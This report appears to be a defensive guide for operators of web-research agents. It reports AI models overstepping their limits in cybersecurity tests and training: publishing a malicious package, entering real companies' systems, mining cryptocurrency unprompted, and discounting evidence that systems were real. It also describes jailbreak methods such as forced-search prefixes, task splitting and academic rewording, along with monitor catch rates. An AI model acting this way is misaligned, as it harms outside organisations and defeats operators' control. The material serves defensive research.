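In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained four open models to answer factual questions by searching. One was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the others were Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. All four had already been instruction-tuned, which means they had been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The researchers used two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and two sources of information, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and live Google results.

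They then gave the models hundreds of harmful requests, and another model scored the responses from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour. It scored how firmly the model declined (refusal), how harmless its whole response was (answer safety) and how harmless each query was (search safety). In the attack condition, a few added words made the model start searching before it could refuse. The table shows scores with live web search, first without the attack and then with it.

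| Model | Algorithm | Refusal | Answer safety | Search safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | PPO | 97 → 84 | 96 → 80 | 38 → 19 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | PPO | 91 → 80 | 91 → 74 | 65 → 32 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | GRPO | 95 → 77 | 93 → 74 | 23 → 9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | GRPO | 96 → 81 | 98 → 86 | 51 → 32 |

(For the two smaller models, the attack scores are averages over five versions of the attack.)

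Without the attack, the two smaller models refused nearly as firmly as they had before search training. They often turned a harmful request into a harmless query. When asked how to launder money, for example, the smaller Qwen model looked up the legal consequences. But the queries were less safe than the answers. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 95 for refusal and 23 for search safety, so a developer who read only its final answers would have missed the unsafe queries.

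Yang and colleagues report that search safety fell by up to 68.6% in Qwen and 69.6% in Llama relative to the models before search training, but their published scores don't support that comparison. The 68.6% figure compares the trained Qwen model without the attack (72.3, using the Wikipedia copy) with the same model under the most effective version of the attack (22.7). The original models also did badly when attacked, scoring about 37 for Qwen and 23 for Llama. The trained Qwen model's average of 32 is only 5 points below the original's. Most of the drop therefore comes from the attack, and search training makes an existing weakness somewhat worse. The trained models were also more persistent, following one harmful query with several more specific ones, while the originals tended to stop or change the subject.

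The proposed cause is a conflict between how the model learned to search and how it normally refuses. Training gave the highest reward for a correct answer, a little for a search that found the right passage, and almost none for declining to answer. All the training questions were harmless, so a good query usually stayed close to the wording of the question. Refusal normally begins in the first words of a response. If the model searches first, it copies the harmful request into a query before any refusal has begun, and the pages it retrieves then lead it further into the subject. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose while search safety under attack fell.

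The researchers also found signs of this change inside the models. They compared a model's internal activity at the start of harmful and harmless queries, and treated the average difference as a direction from harmless to harmful. By the end of training, when the models were under attack, their activity at the start of a query lay about 2.5 times as far in the harmful direction as before. The researchers then reduced the reward whenever a query moved in that direction. This required no harmful training examples and only 0.3% more computing, and it hardly affected accuracy.

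With the penalty, search safety under attack was 39.7 for Qwen and 24.8 for Llama, slightly better than the original models. The penalty undid the damage from search training but left most of the original weakness in place. The team tested it only against the attack they had used to find the problem, so a different attack might still work.

### A safety reward for each query

Also in October 2025, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues released *SafeSearch: Do Not Trade Safety for Utility in LLM Search Agents*, which is separate from Dong and colleagues' SafeSearch tests of planted search results. Zhan's team measured how often agents gave harmful answers when free to decide whether to search. The table shows the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a standard set of 313 harmful requests.

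| Model | Without search | As a search agent | After search training | After training with SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 31.3% | 52.7% | 63.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 14.3% | 27.3% | 36.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 8.8% | 7.9% | – | – |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, 8 billion | 1.9% | 11.2% | – | – |

In their summary, Zhan and colleagues report that harmful answers were up to twice as frequent as in the base models, and up to three times as frequent after search training. The effect varied more widely than that, from no rise in the largest Qwen model's rate to an almost sixfold rise in the Mistral model's, which started very low.

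The training algorithm also mattered. The table's post-training results are for PPO. With GRPO, ordinary search training lowered the 7-billion-parameter agent's harmful rate to 20.0%. Yang and colleagues found that GRPO did more damage than PPO, but they measured queries under attack rather than answers to plain requests. Developers can't predict the effect from the choice of algorithm, so they have to test each trained model.

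SafeSearch mixes about 79,000 factual questions with about 12,000 harmful requests during training. Factual questions earn the usual reward for a correct answer. For harmful requests, the reward is approximately

safety reward = 0.5 × (answer score + 0.01 × sum of query scores)

A harmful answer scores −1.5. A safe answer scores from 1 to 4 depending on how helpful it is, so explaining the law or suggesting a lawful alternative scores higher than a bare refusal. A safe query scores 1 and an unsafe one −3.5, and later queries count slightly less.

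When Zhan and colleagues removed the query term from the reward, the 7-billion-parameter agent's harmful rate on StrongREJECT rose from 0.2% to 5.8%, even though one unsafe query lowers the reward by less than 0.02. The term may work because the software applies it at the end of each query, which identifies the step that training should change.

SafeSearch cut the larger agent's harmful answers by more than 90% on all three sets of requests tested, without reducing its accuracy on factual questions. The smaller agent still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the requests in WildTeaming, which were written to get around safeguards. WildTeaming also supplied the harmful requests used in training, so the larger agent's 1.9% rate of harmful answers on this set may overstate how well it would resist unfamiliar tricks.

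It is harder to judge how much usefulness the agent lost. The larger agent now searched on 4.9% of StrongREJECT requests, down from 68.6%. Its safe answers became more helpful on two sets but less helpful on WildTeaming, where their helpfulness score fell from 2.88 to 2.16 on the four-point scale. The factual questions were mostly trivia, so they don't show whether the agent would now refuse a reporter who asks how money launderers work. A developer who uses this method should also test it on legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

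Filters were a poor substitute for training. Blocking unsafe queries lowered the search-trained agent's harmful rate from 36.3% to only 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents lowered it to only 35.2%. A model can write a harmful answer from what it already knows, even if every page it reads is harmless.

### Tests of larger models

All these models are small and open, with at most 32 billion parameters, and commercial agents have further safeguards. Tests from 2026 include some larger models, but these tests measure the effect of reading web pages, not the effect of training models to search.

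Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, told agents to open a given page and then carry out a harmful request based on it. Across eight open models, the share of responses that at least partly complied rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with one. Even pages that warned against the activity made most of the models more compliant. One model wrote a bomb threat after reading a fire warden's page on evacuation and incident reporting, though it had refused without the page. Unrelated pages had no such effect, so the researchers think a relevant page activates knowledge that the model already has.

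Most commercial models were much less affected. On a five-point scale of harm, pages with warnings raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1, compared with an average of 0.45 for the open models. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose by 0.61, more than the open-model average. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five open models harmful questions and selected Wikipedia articles. All five gave more harmful answers when an article contained the answer. When the articles were only related to the subject, three models were about as safe as they were without articles, or safer. This second result fits poorly with the finding about warning pages. The instructions may explain the difference, since Nawal and colleagues explicitly told the agent to use the page for the harmful request.

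*Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test of a recent commercial model. GPT-5.4 refused every StrongREJECT request when asked directly. When it ran inside WebThinker, an open research agent that plans, searches and writes reports, it complied with 10% of them. Rewording the requests to sound like academic research raised this to 51%. None of these tests compares a leading model before and after search training, so the size of that training's effect in current products is unknown.

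### What an agent adds to a search engine

Refusals do little to stop users who hide the purpose of their requests. An operator can decide which tasks need close checks by considering what the agent lets someone do that an ordinary search engine does not.

Web research agents aid the profiling of private people mainly by lowering its cost. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent to identify the person by searching the web. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

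A skilled investigator could use the same clues, but might need hours per person. At three hours each, 10,000 people would take one investigator about 15 years of full-time work. An agent could attempt all 10,000 for $10,000 to $40,000. At the rates in the experiment, it would identify about 6,700 correctly and attach the wrong name to about 740, and the people wrongly named could face harassment over posts they didn't write.

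The experiment probably overstates success against people trying to stay anonymous, because its subjects had chosen to reveal who they were. In a harder test using partly redacted interviews with scientists, the agent identified 9 of the 33 who had discussed their past research, although the researchers had to judge these matches by hand.

Criminals and governments already use models in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage operator who used AI to collect information from public sources and build lists of people to target with deceptive emails. The report also covers surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one group of romance and investment scammers often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine and replied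 to their posts about golf.

Mass scraping is the misuse that depends least on an agent, because ordinary software can already download millions of files. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys left in the code. Separate software collected email addresses from organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model can help such a person write the software and interpret the results. An agent can also read pages with different layouts without needing a new program for each, which makes scraping thousands of small sites more practical. The volume makes this misuse fairly easy to detect, and the page budgets in the fetch layer would stop much of it.

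Fake engagement is different because a search engine can't post, like or reply. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that a group used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts for paying clients with political aims. The accounts reached tens of thousands of real users. Claude wrote material and decided how the accounts should engage with other people's posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a comment-spamming operation that apparently came from the Philippines. The simplest prevention is to give research agents read-only tools, although an agent could still inflate a page's view count by opening it repeatedly.

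An agent often adds little to any single piece of dangerous technical knowledge. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found answers to 987 harmful questions in Wikipedia alone, 304 of them about explosives, and a person could find those answers with a search engine. The agent contributes by collecting scattered pieces, resolving contradictions and arranging the result as a usable plan. Chen and colleagues found that research agents produced more detailed and practical reports than the same models did alone. They did not compare the agents with people using a search engine, so their results don't show how much more a determined person could achieve with an agent.

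Laboratories' misuse reports can't settle that question either, because they cover only the cases that investigators noticed. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases, and says that they aren't typical of misuse. The reports do show that people have misused Claude for biological research and weapons software, as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summarises.

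### How splitting a task hides its purpose

Suppose a man wants to find a former partner who has moved away to escape him. He tells the orchestrator that he is organising a reunion. One subagent looks for clinics that employ people in her profession, another reads the results of local running clubs, and a third searches public photographs of community events. Each task is harmless on its own, but the combined report could reveal where she works and where she will be on Sunday morning.

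No subagent could have recognised the danger. The orchestrator had all the pieces but was given a false reason for them. Users can also split the task themselves by giving each piece to a separate conversation. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a researcher used this method to get around safeguards and identified 6 of 24 interviewed scientists.

Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of splitting, web access and other features. They gave StrongREJECT requests to the model QwQ-32B in five setups and had another model judge whether it complied:

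| Setup | Complied |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 7% |
| With a professional role, such as research assistant | 16% |
| With a role and web access | 19% |
| With a role, web access and long examples | 23% |
| Full research agent with many steps | 42% |

The largest increase came with the full multi-step system. Removing web access from that system left compliance about the same but made the reports less detailed and harmful. So in this experiment, dividing the work did more to weaken refusals, and the web mainly supplied detail. (The study's most prominent figure, a rise from 7% to 49%, counts every answer without a standard refusal phrase, so the judged figures are a better guide.)

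Measurements of the model's internal activity suggest why. While the model was reading web pages for one step of a task, its activity resembled its activity on harmless material. At the final writing step, its activity showed clear signs of detecting harmful content, but the activity associated with refusal stayed low. A model that would refuse the original request may therefore still write the report if it is given the writing step.

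An operator can send each subagent the user's original request along with its task, so that the subagent can notice when its work serves a harmful aim. This adds few tokens, but it doesn't help when the user has lied about the aim.

Misusers also split some operations across companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that they may use different models at different stages of an operation, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. One company may see only the translation of a message, while another sees the search for its recipients. Companies that share information about such cases can sometimes connect the parts.

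### Four places to check

Since no single point in the process reveals everything, an operator needs checks at several points:

| What the check reads | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The original request | A stated harmful purpose | Neutral wording or a false reason |
| Each query | Direct searches for harmful material | Harmless pieces of a harmful task |
| The pattern of queries | Many searches that converge on one private person or one dangerous process | Work divided among accounts or companies |
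| The final report | Harm that appears only when the pieces come together | Harm already done by the searches themselves |

Nawal and colleagues' experiments show that the first check depends mostly on the wording of the request. When they gave a safety classifier the request and the web page together, it caught 86.1% of harmful pairs and wrongly flagged none of 488 harmless ones. When they replaced the request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same page, it caught only 35.0% of the harmful pairs.

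The second check is in the fetch layer, which can screen queries before sending them. This is the only check that protects the search service and the people searched for, because the later ones act after the information has been collected. It is also useful during training, when nobody reads the answers. The developer can record the share of queries the classifier flags at each stage and investigate if that share rises.

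The third check requires every query to carry an identifier for its task and its user, so that software can group the queries made by different subagents. To detect when a task is building a profile of someone, the software could count the kinds of fact it collects about that person. Ordinary research often collects a name and an employer, but an employer, a home address, a daily routine and the names of children are together a reason to stop. The question about the boards of seventy companies would pass because it collects only one fact about each of about 700 people.

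The orchestrator's plan is a good place to apply this check early, because it lists all the subtasks together before any subagent starts and a separate model can read it in one call. The orchestrator may add subtasks later, so the software has to repeat the check when the plan changes.

The fourth check works best on material that is dangerous in itself, such as assembled weapons instructions. Nawal and colleagues' filter on finished responses reduced the agents' harmful compliance to 5.1%, but its false-positive figure was 21% to 25%. On the usual definition, this means it blocked more than a fifth of harmless responses, though the figure could instead be the share of its alarms that were false. A research product could not use such a filter without a second check on its decisions.

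Chen and colleagues tested a monitor that reads the model's internal activity after each step and ends the task once six steps have looked harmful. Compliance with harmful requests on the StrongREJECT benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. The researchers warn that the monitor may also stop legitimate work, but they did not measure how often. Only operators who can read the model's internal activity can use this method, which excludes most customers of commercial models.

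### False alarms in a million queries

Harmful queries, like illegal pages in a training collection, are so rare that even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an operator's agents send a million queries in a week, across 20,000 tasks with 50 queries each. Five of these tasks contain 20 harmful queries each, for a total of 100. The classifier catches 90% of harmful queries and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

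The filter flags 90 harmful queries and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Reviewing them all at a minute each would take about 168 hours. Blocking every flagged query automatically would disrupt many harmless tasks. If the errors are independent, a harmless task with 50 queries has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, so nearly 8,000 of the week's tasks would lose at least one search.

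A classifier that makes no errors in a small test can still raise many false alarms in use. Nawal and colleagues found no errors among 488 harmless cases, but the true error rate could still be about 0.6%, which would mean up to 6,000 false alarms in a million harmless queries.

Judging whole tasks works much better. If the operator reviews only tasks with at least five flagged queries, and errors are independent, the reviewer would see all five harmful tasks and about three harmless ones, for a total of about eight reviews instead of 10,000.

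This calculation is too favourable, partly because a user who splits a task well will send queries that look harmless. If the classifier flags only 10% of them instead of 90%, the chance that the task reaches five flags falls to about 7%. Counting flagged queries therefore can't replace checking what the queries have in common.

The classifier's errors are also correlated within a task. A reporter who investigates bomb-making groups will set it off repeatedly in one task. If one task in a hundred is legitimate work of this kind, about 200 harmless tasks will reach the reviewer along with the five harmful ones. Only about 2% of the reviewed tasks would be harmful, and nearly all the others would belong to people with good reasons for their searches.

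### The cost to legitimate users

Journalists, security researchers, abuse investigators and human rights groups often need to run the same searches as the people they study. A reporter who traces the owner of an anonymous account that spreads threats follows the same steps as a stalker. Software that checks only the queries could not distinguish Lermen and colleagues' experiment, which had ethical approval, from mass profiling.

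An operator can't prevent misuse by taking users at their word. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Even a real record of security research therefore doesn't rule out crime. Checking credentials is still useful because it gives the operator someone to hold responsible, but it favours staff of large organisations over freelancers. It also means that people who investigate powerful governments have to reveal who they are.

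The response to an alarm should depend on the possible harm and on how much the agent adds to what the user could do alone. Refusing a question whose answer is in any encyclopedia achieves little, since the user can look it up. A request for a full profile of a private person deserves a stricter response, because the agent does in minutes what would otherwise take hours, and the person who could be harmed is not in the conversation. The agent could still help with public information, such as a company's ownership or an official's published decisions, and leave out home addresses and family members.

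Before closing an account, the operator should have a person read the whole task, not only the flagged queries, and let the user explain. The operator should also protect its records, because a log that links all of a journalist's searches by task and user could reveal a confidential source to anyone who obtains it. The operator can delete queries from unflagged tasks after a short period and restrict who may read the rest.

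## Limiting, monitoring and stopping what agents do on outside systems

Checks on queries and reports control what a user can learn through an agent. But an agent can also change things on other people's systems, sometimes without being asked. The operator can prevent most of this with network limits if every request has to pass through them.

### How research turns into action

Web requests can use several methods, including GET, which fetches a page, and POST, which usually submits something like a form. Under web standards, GET requests should only read data, so crawlers and caches send them freely, but some sites don't follow the standards. A link that cancels a subscription, confirms an order or reserves a library book may take effect as soon as any program opens it. An agent that opens every link on a page to see where it leads will trigger these actions too.

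An agent that submits a form or opens an account can create obligations for its user. In the question about the boards of seventy companies, a data provider might offer its list of directors to anyone who fills in a contact form. If the agent enters the user's details, a salesperson starts calling, and the user may have accepted terms they never saw.

An agent's fetch tool may allow only GET, but if the agent can run its own code, it can write a program that sends any request to any address unless the network blocks it.

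An operator can sort access by how hard the effects are to undo:

| Access | Examples | What can still go wrong | Default for a research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Opening a public page, searching | Load on the site, private data in an address, links that act when opened | Allowed through the fetch layer |
| Reversible effects | Saving a draft, filling a shopping basket | Someone relies on the change before the agent undoes it | Only on sites that a person has approved |
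| Lasting effects | Sending a message, buying, publishing, deleting | Nobody can take it back | A person confirms each action |

### Anthropic's four incidents

In 2026 several AI developers found that their models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden text called a flag.

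Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents involving seven runs. The security company Irregular, a contractor, had built the exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. No prompt specified which systems a model could attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

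| Model | What led it outside | What it did there | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document mentioned a software package that nobody had registered | Published a malicious package under that name and used a password leaked by a security company's scanner to enter that company's database | The session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into neighbouring machines that belonged to other organisations | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
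| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in one run, probably deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's information | The model used up its token budget |

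Removing a published package does not undo earlier installations. The public registry removed this one within an hour, but 15 outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that examine new packages, which limited the damage.

Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. In July, it wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September, it had concluded that this explanation gave too much weight to what the models said they believed, and it identified two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

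The evidence for bias is clearest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had called the evidence real at only 1% of its actions and simulated at 72%, and did not address the question at the rest. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the copies had to answer the question and the original model did not have to. But when the original did take a position, it chose "simulated" more than 60 times as often as "real".

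This explanation doesn't fit every case. Opus 4.7 accepted that the company was real and assumed it had permission. The early Opus 4.6 treated the machines it entered as part of the exercise, but never described its surroundings as simulated.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with small changes, and found that telling the agent it was not allowed access worked much better than giving it clues that the company was real. Without any change, Opus 4.7 continued to act on the real company's site in about 69% of replays. Showing it a registration record for a business several years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice from the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the agent only read from the site. A message from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

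The effect of such messages fades quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing in its context, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rule at the top of a prompt may have little effect after hundreds of tool calls, so the operator also needs limits that don't depend on the model.

Agents also need a way to give up. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its impossible exercise, but another misconfiguration had broken the quit command. When Anthropic offered the internal research model a permitted way to quit, the model used it within four turns in every replay that started from the point where it lost its target.

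### Similar cases elsewhere

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Irregular, which ran the test, had inadvertently given the model internet access (Fortune, 2026). Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May during another Irregular test, apparently without retrieving any information (Kerns, 2026).

In OpenAI's case, by contrast, an agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that several agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, over several days. Each of Anthropic's runs involved only one agent.

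These cases are weak evidence of how often agents behave this way, partly because they aren't independent. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison links Irregular to the incidents at all four companies, so one contractor's mistake could have caused several of them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, in 10 of which agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35.

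Broader searches found far fewer cases. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as its four, though most of those runs presumably had no open internet access. METR (2026), which tests models for several developers, reported after an initial scan that it had no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during its own evaluations. The risk is therefore low in most settings, but high for some models when they have open network access, are instructed to attack and run without filters.

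In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether such improvements come from better training or from awareness of being tested.

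### ROME: network activity during training

The case closest to an ordinary training run comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent that writes and runs code. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team suspected a faulty network setting or an intruder, but the violations recurred across several runs. The engineers then compared the firewall alert times with the reinforcement learning records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. In one episode it opened a remote connection from the training system to an outside address. In others it used the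 company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

The agent hadn't been prompted to do any of this, and the tasks didn't require it. The team thinks the behaviour was a side effect of reinforcement learning, but the matching timestamps only identify which episodes produced the traffic, not why the agent acted as it did or whether mining ever increased its reward. The account also doesn't include the number of episodes involved. The important detail for an operator is that the firewall alerted the team to the behaviour, while the training charts gave no sign of it.

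### What carries over to research agents

Most of these models had been told to break into something, and all could run code, so their behaviour doesn't show that an agent looking for company directors is likely to attack websites. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where its products also have filters. An agent with only a read-only fetch tool could not have published the malicious package.

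But some of the conditions that led these models to overstep are common in research, where many questions have no answer that the agent can find. Anthropic gave its models ordinary programming and data tasks that they couldn't finish without crossing a boundary of their sandbox, the isolated environment they work in. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. An automated tester designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates overstate what happens in normal work. The results still show that an agent can overstep without a hacking task, and that an operator has to test the particular model it uses.

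Training on recreated websites could add to the problem, because nothing the agent does there has consequences. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable because the websites or applications were fake. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had no available solution. At the same rate, a run with OpenWebRL's 54,000 rollouts would include about 14 such episodes. Nobody has measured whether this behaviour carries over to live sites, but removing unsolvable tasks is worthwhile anyway.

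### Stages of access

An agent should gain access in steps. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, sets out this sequence for agents that can take real actions on websites:

| Stage | Environment | Irreversible actions? | Human confirmation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded runs | Logs | No | No |
| Training on preferred and rejected actions | Logs and a checker's verdicts | No | No |
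| Reinforcement learning | Sandbox or imitation back end | No | No |
| Final testing | Dry run | No | Perhaps |
| Production | Live system | Only within limits on scope and rate | Yes, for risky actions |

In a dry run, the software records what the agent would have submitted but doesn't send it. Verma keeps reinforcement learning off live systems because an exploring agent could press a real delete button thousands of times overnight.

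Research agents need a stage between the dry run and production in which they can read live pages but can't submit anything. Short periods of live training or testing belong in this stage. An agent that only reads can keep this restriction permanently, even in a finished product.

The operator needs a condition for each promotion. Verma's conditions for the later stages mostly measure ability, such as rising success in the sandbox, so the operator should add a test of restraint. For example, an agent could move up after completing a set number of dry-run tasks without attempting a forbidden action. If it makes no such attempt in n tasks, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3/n. After 300 clean tasks, the rate could still be 1%, or 200 attempts a week in a product that handles 20,000 tasks a week. After 3,000 clean tasks, there could still be 20 attempts a week. Testing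 at this scale can identify a bad agent, but it can't justify removing the network limits.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Anthropic now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It advises outside testers to block every connection except the one to the model's own interface, and to verify this before every evaluation. A research system also needs a connection to the fetch layer, but the environment where the agent runs code should have no other route out.

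Before each run, a small program can check that direct internet access is blocked by trying to open an outside test page. The run starts only if the attempt fails. The check has to cover every machine the agent can use, because Anthropic's internal research model reached the internet through the target machines in an exercise. If the agent's code needs software libraries, the operator can supply stored copies instead of opening the network.

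For a read-only agent, the fetch layer should then allow only GET requests and HEAD requests, which retrieve a page's headers without its content. Some sites use POST for ordinary searches, so the operator will need a short list of exceptions. Full browsers are harder to control this way because many pages send POST requests to load content. In a browser, the software has to block form submissions and clicks on buttons that change something, which is less reliable than blocking a request method.

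Agents should browse without logging in to avoid triggering actions when they open links, since a site can rarely change an account without knowing whose it is. Confirmation links in emails are an exception because they contain a code that identifies the recipient. The fetch layer should also block URLs containing words such as "unsubscribe", "confirm" or "delete". This will block some harmless pages, such as an article on how to delete cookies, so the fetch layer should tell the agent clearly that it refused the request, rather than return an error that might lead the agent to retry.

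Rules on which sites an agent can contact can be strict without affecting much research. An agent looking up directors doesn't need to contact the operator's internal systems, a payment service or a site that creates email accounts. If an allowed page redirects elsewhere, the fetch layer should check the new address as if the agent had requested it directly.

When a task needs a login, the operator should create a separate account for it, with read-only rights where the site offers them. The fetch layer can keep the password and add it to approved requests, so the model never has it. If all agents shared one account, the operator could not withdraw access from a single task. Accounts should also expire, because in AISI's case later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

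The prompt should state the same limits. Anthropic recommends writing them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the model then finds that it does have access, the instruction still applies, and the model doesn't have to work out what a false claim means.

### Logs and alarms

The fetch layer should record each request's time, method, full URL, destination after redirects, amount of data sent, response code, and the rule that allowed or refused it. It should also record the identifiers of the task, subagent and tool call, and, during training, those of the rollout and training step. Subagents shouldn't supply these identifiers themselves. Instead, the software that starts a subagent can give it a credential that the fetch layer recognises, and the fetch layer can refuse any request without one.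 The logs should be stored where agents can't write to them. Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, likewise recommends tamper-resistant logs and the minimum permissions for each task.

Deleting old queries protects users' privacy, but problems can be discovered months later. In August, Anthropic found an incident that dated from January. A compromise is to delete the search text and full addresses early, and keep the time, site, method and task number for a year. At 200 bytes per request, records of 10 million requests, OpenWebRL's middle estimate, would take up only 2 gigabytes.

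Alarms should respond to unusual destinations as well as unusual rates. Mythos 5 started looking for an email provider at about action 85 and published its package at about action 1,400. An alarm on the first email provider would have left about 1,300 actions in which to stop the run. A rate alarm might not have gone off, because the run lasted many hours and made no sudden burst of requests to one site. The limiter already caps traffic to each site, so a rate alarm should go off when a task keeps hitting the cap.

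A task should stop the first time an agent tries to connect without using the fetch layer, requests an internal address, or repeatedly fails to log in. These events are rare in legitimate research, so this rule will seldom interrupt it. Weaker signals, such as a visit to a site that is new to the agent, should only add to a score or go to a reviewer.

Monitoring also has to stop agents automatically. AISI's agents had been taking unauthorised actions since July 25, but its general security monitoring detected them only on July 28. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring of each test. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

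Monitors that rely on a model's judgement can work much better in some cases than in others. Anthropic ran one of its product filters over three of the incidents and found that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Fixed rules about methods and destinations are cruder, but the operator can predict what they will block.

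### Stopping a task completely

Ending the orchestrator's process doesn't end the task, because its subagents may continue, their code may keep running, and the fetch layer may still have requests waiting to retry. If 300 subagents each have three requests queued, a site could receive 900 more after the operator believes the task is over. The order in which the operator stops these parts also affects the outcome.

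1. Cancel the task's pass in the fetch layer, so that it refuses every new request with that task number. This works even if the other steps fail.
2. Delete the task's queued requests and retries, and close connections that are still open.
3. Stop the orchestrator before the subagents. Otherwise it may treat them as failed and start replacements.
4. Stop the subagents and the environments where they run code, after saving their state for the investigation.
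5. Disable any accounts or keys that the task used.

When a rollout is stopped during training, the developer also has to remove its task from the pool. Otherwise, software that collects rollouts until it has enough useful ones, as OpenWebRL's does, could replace the stopped rollout with another attempt at the same task.

An operator should practice stopping a harmless task that has many subagents and a full queue, and measure how long requests keep going out after the stop. The rehearsal should also test the agent's own command for giving up, since that command's failure contributed to one of Anthropic's incidents.

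### From a complaint to a correction

Suppose a developer is running a short stage of training in which its agent reads live websites but is not meant to change anything on them. At 9:10 one morning, the owner of a small historical archive writes to the contact address in the agent's request header to report that the archive received 320 orders for scans of old letters overnight. The archive's catalogue has a "request a scan" link that places an order as soon as a program opens it.

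1. At 9:20 an engineer searches the log for the archive's address, allowing a few minutes either way in case the clocks differ. All 320 requests have the same task number. They came from 16 rollouts, eight in each of two training steps, and each rollout opened the link for about 20 letters.

2. At 9:25 she closes the archive's site to every agent, stops the task and pauses the live stage. The log confirms that the last request left before 9:26.

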